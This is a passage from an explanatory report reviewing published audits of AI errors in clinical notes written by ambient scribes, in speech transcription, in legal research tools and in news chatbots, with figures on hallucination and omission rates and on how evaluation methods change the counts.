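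The judges in these systems start from the written text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges can also notice missing facts. Fox works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems. The team made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. In 293 pairs the flawed note left out a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it added or altered one.

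The researchers compared 98 notes written by clinicians with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact. They could not use the notes unchanged as the answer key, so they listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the notes to match. Deleting a fact from a corrected note was also difficult, because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place.

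The judge scored both notes in a pair, and the researchers counted how often the flawed one scored lower, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered content but only 50% to 63% for omissions. For Composo's own production judge, the rates were similarly far apart, at 89% and 52%.

A clinic has no perfect version of a note to compare it with, so the team also gave the judges single notes. Among the designs that gave numerical scores, the most sensitive flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the perfect ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges instructed to check completeness and answer yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the perfect ones.

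Fox and colleagues suggest that asking "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to examine. Biro makes a similar point about recognition and recall in doctors.

Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. The researchers tested this on a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled wrong statements. Adding an instruction to check completeness raised the share of flawed texts flagged from 88% to 97%, but it also raised false alarms from 53% to 73%, so the judge was no better at telling good texts from bad.

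Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better. A system that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the perfect notes. A single long prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Part of the gain probably came from extra computing, because the eight simple designs had no allowance for reasoning before answering. In the paired test, the long prompt did little better than chance on omissions until it was given this allowance.

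If a clinic ran the long prompt on 1,000 notes, 150 of which had an important omission, the prompt would flag about 55 of those 150 and 53 of the 850 complete notes. Almost half the alarms would be false, and 95 incomplete notes would pass. The step-by-step system would raise only about 23 false alarms but would miss 113 omissions. Both are more useful than a judge that cannot detect omissions at all. The step-by-step system also identifies the missing fact, which makes its alarms quick to check. But a doctor could not assume that an unflagged note is complete. The real figures might also differ, since the thresholds that suited the test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

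### From a score to a signed document

A benchmark score is an average, so it doesn't measure how errors are spread across the individual documents a professional signs. Suppose each claim in a draft has a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent, a draft with 40 claims has a 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, chance of containing none, so a third of drafts have at least one error. If errors cluster, the same number of false claims affects fewer drafts. The roughly 40 false claims in 100 such drafts could be in 40 different drafts or all in four very bad ones. Precision would be 99% in both cases, but the reviewers' task would be quite different.

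Averages also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Most of the wrong answers involved reading images, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an AI scribe invents a finding. The drop still matters to anyone buying a scribe, because a hospital that tries a product once on each of 50 sample consultations will not know whether a second run would produce the same notes, or whether a slightly different conversation would produce a new error.

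Scores are most useful for comparing tools on the same test. If the same judge finds that one scribe adds unsupported claims half as often as another on long consultations, that scribe is probably the better choice for that kind of work. Comparing scores from different tests is much riskier. In their audit of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found that changing only the review instruction raised the share of suspected errors that an AI reviewer confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

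Even a perfect measurement of the drafts would give only *h*, not the detection rate *c*. A hospital that wants to know the error rate in its signed notes has to compare a sample of them with the recordings before deleting the audio.

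## Audits of AI-written medical notes

Several research teams have compared AI-written notes with what was said in the consultation, almost always before a doctor had edited the notes. In the most detailed of these audits, from August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. They found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes under a strict standard of review, and in 96.5% of a sample of the same notes under a lenient standard.

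In 57 of the consultations, British doctors talked to actors. Another 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40, so no real patients took part. Two of the products, which the researchers call Scribes B and C, worked from audio. Scribe A worked from transcripts and wrote each note in two formats, so it produced half of the notes.

### Three scribes and 618 errors

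An AI model searched every note twelve times, once for each of eleven kinds of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and discarded more than half as unimportant. Two models from different developers then checked each of the remaining 5,898 against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any error they could justify rejecting. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed errors in 177 notes. Different searches often found the same mistake, so the number of separate mistakes is smaller, perhaps 265 by the researchers' own grouping. Counting flawed notes instead of errors avoids this double counting.

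The largest group of errors, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B's note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Scribe C turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Another 93 errors were invented names or sexes. One patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Scribe A left out diagnoses the doctor had stated aloud (53 errors), and the other two products turned words such as "yesterday" into calendar dates (44 errors).

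Invented examinations like the one in the teacher's note accounted for 42 errors. In ten consultations where no examination took place, Scribes B and C wrote up findings as if the doctor had observed them. In one telephone call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note included a physical examination section describing the rash. The researchers could not tell how many of the other consultations were remote, so they could not calculate a rate per telephone call. In a rarer type of error, two products recorded that a thumb splint had been applied, when the doctor had proposed one and immediately changed it to a wrist brace.

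The study's design partly explains some of these errors. The products had no patient records, whereas a scribe in a hospital would often have the patient's name, sex and appointment date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of flawed notes to 24.8%. The share of flawed notes also varied by set of consultations, from 43.4% for the British recordings to 13.5% for ten conversations that one researcher wrote without knowing about the traps planted in the others. Scribe A had the lowest rate, 21.3%, compared with just over 40% for the other two, but it worked from transcripts, so it could not mishear anything.

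Fox's address on the paper is at Composo, and Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications* names Fox as the company's chief executive. Composo says its software helps evaluate applications built on language models, so it stands to gain if buyers distrust the error rates that scribe makers publish. The researchers declare this interest and say that they used none of their commercial products in the measurements. They released their prompts, their code and the transcript evidence for every error, but did not name the three scribes or release the notes. Outsiders can therefore rerun the method but cannot check the figures for these products.

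### How the instruction changes the count

In the same paper, Fox and colleagues had the stricter of the two reviewing models rejudge all 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of the notes. They kept the evidence and settings the same, but this time told the model to confirm anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors confirmed | Share of 1,295 | Notes with at least one |
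|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject if it can | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Milder model, told to reject if it can | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, told to confirm anything worth correcting | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the count more than eightfold. Every error the strict panel confirmed was also confirmed under the lenient instruction, so the two standards differ only in their threshold for counting something as an error. Changing the model had a smaller effect but still doubled the share of flawed notes. Adding the second and third models to the stricter model made almost no difference.

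Confirmation rates varied by type of error. Across the whole audit, the strict panel confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The strict panel and the lenient reviewer differed most on text under the wrong heading. In the sample, the panel confirmed 4.3% of these cases and the lenient reviewer 88.5%.

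A review by two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, suggests that the strict count is too low. They assessed a mixture of errors that the panel had confirmed and errors that it had rejected despite rating them important, without knowing which were which. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors, which suggests few false alarms, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones genuine. Since they accepted 45 of the 46 items, they may have been inclined to agree that any flagged passage was wrong. Clinicians can be much less likely to notice errors when they have to find them unaided. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes and clinicians without help found them in 6.2%.

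Neither 28% nor 97% is therefore the definitive error rate for these scribes. A hospital might reasonably use the strict standard to look for dangerous errors and the lenient one to estimate how much editing its doctors will have to do. It would still need to be careful when comparing products, even on identical consultations. Under the strict standard, the share of suspected errors confirmed was about four and a half times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient standard, it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking.

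### Twenty approved products and two recordings

Government buyers have also tested AI scribes, but less carefully. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, the Auditor General of Ontario (2026) reviewed how the Canadian province chose the scribes that its health workers can buy from approved vendors. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals commented on the resulting notes.

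All 20 vendors that won approval had submitted notes with inaccuracies. Nine had submitted notes containing fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen had missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six had done so in both.

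These failures had little effect on the vendors' scores. Accuracy counted for about 4% of the bid score (20 of 530 points), while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Bidders needed 371 points overall but no minimum for accuracy, so a bidder could have scored zero on accuracy and still won approval.

Nine of the 20 vendors (45%) produced at least one note with a fabrication, but the share of notes with fabrications may be lower because each vendor was tested on two recordings. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes contained fabrications, or 23% to 45%.

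Even an exact count of the failures in the 40 notes would not give a rate for ordinary practice, because the notes describe only two conversations. If the doctor in one recording mumbled the name of the drug, for example, many products would get it wrong, and the twelve failures would reflect one unclear word. Testing another 20 products on the same recordings would not help. Estimating how often scribes fail requires many consultations, with different patients, accents, illnesses and noise levels.

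The vendors also generated the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario points out that they could have processed a recording several times or altered the result. If any did, their notes would look better than the product's usual work. The episode is better evidence about the purchasing process than about scribes in general, although it is alarming that 12 of 20 approved products recorded a wrong drug.

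### Errors that doctors notice

Two smaller studies used doctors instead of AI reviewers. In one, Biro and colleagues turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Junior doctors read the doctor's part aloud, a researcher read the patient's, and two commercial AI scribes produced 44 drafts. The junior doctors then found 127 mistakes in 31 of the drafts (70%). Of these mistakes, 88 were omissions, 20 were additions or wrong statements, and the rest were irrelevant or misplaced text, so the 70% figure is not a hallucination rate. The reviewers had also just read the script, which made it easier for them to notice omissions than it would be for a doctor at the end of a busy clinic.

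*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) covers real consultations at the University of California, Davis. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians there used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts from their own clinics. They reported omissions in 18% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real remarks that the software had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

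The physicians judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. Errors they missed were not counted, so the true error rates were probably higher. They had also volunteered to try the software early, and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for. But they had been in the room, so they could recognise examinations done in silence, which a transcript would not show.

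Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one of Biro's products and 54% for the other, but only 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' audit. Much of the difference probably comes from Fox's strict panel, which rejected most suspected omissions. In a quarter of 40 sampled rejections, the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. If the panel had confirmed omissions as readily as fabrications, omissions would have been its largest category of error. The figures are much closer as a share of notes, with an omission in 15.4% of Fox's notes and 18% of Taylor's.

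### How often doctors' own notes are wrong

None of these figures shows whether AI drafts are worse than the notes they replace. Clinicians' notes also contain errors, and all 98 of those in Fox's study of AI judges did. A fair comparison needs both kinds of note from the same consultations, judged by the same people.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared AI-written notes with physicians' notes using recordings of 97 real visits from October 2024. For each visit, an AI scribe made by the company Suki wrote one note and a physician in the relevant specialty wrote another. Two clinicians rated both without knowing which was which. They flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. All the researchers had ties to Suki, which makes this unfavourable result more believable than a favourable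 one would have been. Despite the hallucinations, the raters preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%, and found the AI notes more thorough and better organised.

The 20% for physicians is surprisingly high, given that they wrote from a recording they could replay. Some of it may reflect reasonable inferences that the raters counted as inventions. If so, the same standard may also have inflated the 31%, and the gap between the two figures is more informative than either one. However, the physicians had not attended the visits, and only one wrote the notes for each specialty, so their error rate may differ from that of a doctor who saw the patient and wrote the note in a hurry afterwards.

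Ashok Reddy and colleagues found a larger advantage for people. In their study, described in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. According to NEJM Clinician, three clinicians and all 11 scribes wrote notes for each visit, and six raters scored each note. Some recordings were harder to follow, with accents in two, masks in one and background noise in one.

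The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was in a noisy consultation about back pain, for which The Hospitalist reports average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the AI scribes. That suggests poor audio particularly affected the scribes' notes, but five recordings are too few to show how often this happens. The scores come from a questionnaire about qualities such as accuracy, organisation and usefulness, not from a count of errors, so a well-organised note with an invented allergy could outscore a clumsy but accurate one. The questionnaire can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Using six raters per note, as Reddy did, reduces the problem.

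Other comparisons have favoured the software or found little difference. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient clinic, 18 AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 on a similar questionnaire and 18 clinicians' notes averaged 34.6. The AI notes scored slightly lower on accuracy but higher on thoroughness and organisation. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reviews a study of 710 emergency visits that compared AI with human scribes (assistants employed to take notes). The AI notes were similar in quality for adult patients and worse for children.

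In Palm's study and the outpatient trial, the AI notes were more thorough and better organised than the clinicians' notes, but less accurate. The AI scribes in Reddy's study scored lower on all three measures, according to UW Medicine. Of these comparisons, only Palm's counted hallucinations in both kinds of note, and it found more in the AI notes. One product from 2024 is weak evidence for a general claim, but the result suggests caution about taking an AI note's tidiness as a sign of accuracy.

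### From sentences to notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in clinical notes, one of the lowest published rates. The 31% in the audits by Fox and Palm is a share of notes, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The researchers gave GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, transcripts of 25 simulated consultations and tried 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked each sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences and classed 84 as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

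A doctor signs whole notes, which averaged 29 sentences here. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and errors occur independently, the chance that the note contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

So about 36% of notes would be affected. The same calculation for major hallucinations alone gives about 18%.

That figure would be lower if the hallucinations were concentrated in fewer notes. If each flawed note contained three of the 191 hallucinations, for example, only about 64 of the 450 notes (14%) would have any. The errors did cluster to some extent, since one of the 18 combinations produced 54 hallucinations in its 25 notes, while another produced only three. The combination that produced 54 made the model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note. Listing facts first had helped Fox's AI judges find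 omissions, but here it added errors.

The 1.47% figure is an average over these good and bad prompts, including some the researchers abandoned, so it is not the error rate of any particular product. The preprint by Asgari and colleagues shows that most of the researchers worked at the time for Tortus AI, which makes an ambient scribe. The researchers' best results came from prompts with detailed rules about headings and style, and the version with three hallucinations in 25 notes had no major omissions.

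Asgari's team reports that the notes left out relevant information from 3.45% of transcript sentences. Because transcripts are much longer than notes, this amounts to 1,712 sentences, or nearly four per note. Most omissions were minor, but there were about six major ones for every ten notes.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, cites reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in models, tasks, standards of review and denominators could all contribute to that range. To compare two rates, readers need to know whether each is a share of sentences, errors, notes or products.

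### Words that nobody spoke

Asgari's team gave the model finished transcripts, so their count leaves out anything that speech recognition might have added. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence on that problem in *Careless Whisper*. In 2023 they tested OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 1.4% of the recordings, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but the transcript went on to describe softened butter in a mixing bowl. Another transcript, of someone retelling *Cinderella*, ended with thanks to the audience for watching.

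About 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful because they involved violence, made-up names or illnesses, or false authority such as a link to a website. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for others (1.2%), probably because speakers with aphasia paused more. The researchers found the inventions by running each recording twice and looking for differences, so they would have missed any that came out the same both times.

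When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 affected recordings. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented none, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper had failed on them, which gave every other system an advantage.

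Later tests have also found the problem in speech recognisers from other developers. Researchers now often use recordings without any speech, for which the correct transcript is blank, as Barański and colleagues did in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that a later version of Whisper, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of Barański's recordings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech, reports that four recognisers from other developers produced text for between 25% and 36% of noise recordings, while the system it proposes did so for only 4.5%.

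Developers can also reduce the problem in existing software. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the signals inside large-v3 as it processed audio, which cut the share of non-speech recordings that produced text from 87% to 27%. The starting figure is more than twice Barański's for the same model, presumably because the two teams used different sounds.

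None of these percentages applies directly to consultations, which are mostly speech. But consultations include silences, such as when the doctor types or listens to a patient's chest, and a phrase invented during one would be passed to the language model as an ordinary line of the transcript. An audit that starts from a finished transcript cannot detect such errors. To find them, researchers have to give the scribe audio and check its note against the recording or a transcript that a person has verified.

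### Drafts and signed notes

These audits measure errors in the text that doctors receive. Except for the clinicians' own notes used for comparison, they do not measure how many errors remain in patients' files after review. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how many of the 618 errors they found would have been caught by a doctor before signing. The audits therefore estimate *h* but not the detection rate *c*.

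With *h* at 31.3% and one error per flawed note, about 6% of signed notes would still contain an error if doctors caught 80% of the errors, and about 25% would if they caught only 20%. Doctors do leave errors uncorrected, so the true share is unlikely to be zero, but the audits are compatible with any figure in that range.

Records of edits give a little more information. Taylor had editing data for 960 notes at the University of California, Davis. Physicians typically changed about 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes as drafted. Edits show only what clinicians changed, not the errors they missed. An untouched note may have needed no correction, and a heavily edited one may still contain an invented allergy. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* describes comparisons between real drafts and finalised notes as scarce.

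## Audits of AI answers in legal research and news work

A doctor checking an AI-drafted note can compare it with their memory of the consultation. A lawyer who asks a research tool about an unfamiliar rule, or a reporter who asks one to summarise a stack of court papers, has no such memory. But judgments and published articles usually remain available long after a clinic would have deleted its recording, so anyone can open the cited document and check whether it supports the sentence attached to it. Auditors of legal and news tools have done this and found many real sources that did not support the sentences citing them.

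### How a real case comes to support the wrong rule

Most legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, fetching passages from a database of judgments, statutes and commentary. Many find the best matches by converting the lawyer's question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The links in an answer come from the database, so they normally lead to real documents, but the process does not guarantee that a document supports the sentence that cites it.

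An AI legal research tool can retrieve the wrong case. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case decided by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's surname was Luther and the short opinion used the word "judge" nine times. A passage can also match the question closely but be useless because it comes from another state or a higher court has since overruled it.

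The model can also misread the right case. Besides its holding, the point of law that the court decides, a judgment recounts the facts, each side's arguments and the ruling under appeal, often in language as firm as the holding's. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California court reversed a finding that a ban on running a grocery store in a building was unenforceable. The AI tool on Westlaw, LexisNexis's main rival, reported the reversed finding as the court's decision. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the judgment that had struck it down.

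### 202 questions for three legal tools

These examples come from an audit by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale in spring 2024. LexisNexis was then advertising linked citations that were "100% hallucination-free". The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions in advance so that nobody could accuse them of choosing ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned rules that had changed or that differ between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

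The researchers pasted each question into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI). For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it a legal database.

They graded the answers by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked the citations in the correct ones. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is correct and grounded. "Yes" with no citation is ungrounded, and "yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case about police warnings, is misgrounded. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. A fourth person, who had not seen the original grades, regraded 48 answers and gave the same grade to 85.4% of them.

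| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the rounded figures in the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall only because it so rarely gave a complete answer. It could search only Thomson Reuters's own practice guides, not judgments and statutes. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

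Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long, with the same rate of errors per word, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination, so length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, while faulty reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 61% of Westlaw's.

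Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which made its answers harder to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the claims most likely to be wrong had no source to check.

These rates are now out of date. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers had finished testing the first, and later tests have used other products and measures. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI put about 200 questions on American law to three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to a group of lawyers. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The score covers more than accuracy, so subtracting it from 100% does not give a hallucination rate. The test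 also did not include Lexis or Westlaw. The 2026 legal benchmark from Artificial Analysis and Harvey tests how models handle a task's documents, not how well a product searches a legal database. Neither test shows whether the 17% and 33% rates have fallen.

### A reporter's questions about 300 documents

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three tools that a newsroom might use to search the documents in a long investigation. They used 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM search the uploaded files for relevant passages, and NotebookLM attaches citations to its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro took in the whole collection at once, about 923,000 tokens.

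The researchers wrote five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a narrow request for arguments from one court case, with testimony, data and page numbers. They put each question to each tool with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted at most 100. It therefore produced 10 responses, and the other tools produced 15 each.

Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination: four of ChatGPT's 10, six of Gemini's 15 and two of NotebookLM's 15. (A sentence in the paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the rate is 40% for both either way.) The flawed responses usually had several hallucinations, averaging four for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, or about 36 in all. The researchers rated half of them moderate, meaning false but plausible, and five alarming. In one alarming case,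 ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the cited document.

Hagar and colleagues recommend tools that cite their sources, but NotebookLM's lower hallucination rate is only weak evidence for this. If all three tools were equally reliable, NotebookLM would still do this well by chance about 7% of the time. Half of ChatGPT and Gemini's ten combined failures also came from one question, which asked them to compare a Supreme Court case with a *Washington Post* article about it. They hallucinated in all five of their responses to that question.

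The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. The researchers started with a list of categories such as wrong numbers and wrong dates, but put almost every error they found under "miscellaneous". Two patterns stood out. The tools added descriptions that the documents did not support, for example that an article was for a general audience or that a filing was meant for legal practitioners. They also dropped attributions, turning a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement that TikTok was dangerous, and asserting as their own a worry that a newspaper had quoted from a source. Sometimes they kept a phrase such as "is seen as" without saying who held the view.

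Hagar and colleagues conclude that the tools invented interpretations rather than facts. That is a little generous, because several of the hallucinations were made-up quotations, which are among the worst errors a newspaper can print. Only one researcher marked the responses, and another might have judged differently which were fair summaries and which were unsupported interpretations. But the warning about attribution is useful to editors, since a fact-checker could find every name, date and figure correct and still miss that a senator's opinion had been attributed to the paper.

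### Assistants that answer the public

A reporter who uses NotebookLM chooses the documents and is supposed to check the answer before anyone else reads it, but someone who asks a chatbot about the news gets an answer based on whatever it finds on the web, and no editor checks it first. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a survey in which 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news.

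One of the largest audits of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written each one.

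They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses. That figure includes missing context and missing links, so it is not a hallucination rate. The most common problem was sourcing (31% of responses), which covers both unsupported claims and answers with no links. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, lack of context 14%, and opinion presented as fact 6%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
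|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. Gemini was no less accurate than the others, since all four had significant inaccuracies in 18% to 22% of responses. But 42% of its responses had no direct link to a source, and 54% contained claims about their sources that were wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links to other outlets. The test may have encouraged such claims, because every prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have said it was using that material without doing so.

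Some of the inaccuracies came from outdated information. In late May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Other inaccuracies involved quotations. Of the 1,053 responses that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity produced two quotes that the BBC could not find anywhere and reworded a third, changing a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

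Broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they compete with AI assistants for audiences and some are suing OpenAI over copyright. Their staff rated how the assistants had treated their employers' reporting, which may have made them strict. The share of responses with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Some of that spread could be due to differences between the graders rather than between the languages or the assistants.

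The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so it could compare its results over six months. Responses with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and those that blurred fact and opinion fell from 12% to 3%. Significant inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of 362 and 237 responses. The two rounds also differed in ways that affect the comparison in opposite directions. The second used free versions of the assistants, while the first had mostly used paid ones, but the second also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants.

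In July 2026, Advanced Television was still quoting the 2025 results, but other researchers have tested newer assistants. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 factual questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. They based the questions on each day's stories from six regional BBC services, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian. The best chatbots chose the right answer from a list more than 90% of the time, even for events only hours old. When they had to write the answer themselves, as they would for a real user, their accuracy fell by 11% to 13%. That suggests current assistants answer questions about recent news well, though a right answer can still come with a wrong source.

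In a third test, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The test used 30 such questions on six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

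This is compatible with the EBU's worse results, because rejecting a well-known falsehood is a different task from quoting a politician exactly and linking to the right article. The legal tools were also most accurate on questions with a false premise.

### Which citation errors a quick check finds

The same three citation errors appear in both professions, and they differ in how much work it takes to find them.

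| Error | In legal research | In news | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A paragraph that does not exist in the federal bankruptcy rules | A link to a page on a broadcaster's site that never existed | Looking up the citation or opening the link |
| Real source misdescribed | *Doo v. Packwood*, cited for the opposite of its ruling | A White House page about penalties for fentanyl trafficking, cited for a tariff on "fentanyl-related items" | Reading the source, and sometimes later cases |
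| Lost attribution | A company's announcement, presented as a court's ruling | A senator's opinion, presented as fact | Reading enough of the source to see who is speaking |

An invented source is the easiest error to catch, because a lawyer can look up a case in seconds and software can do it automatically. Searching the cited page for the exact words will also expose most made-up or altered quotations. News readers can't be as sure that a source is invented, because a dead link may look like a deleted article. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that invented links on polarising topics would make people think it had quietly removed its coverage.

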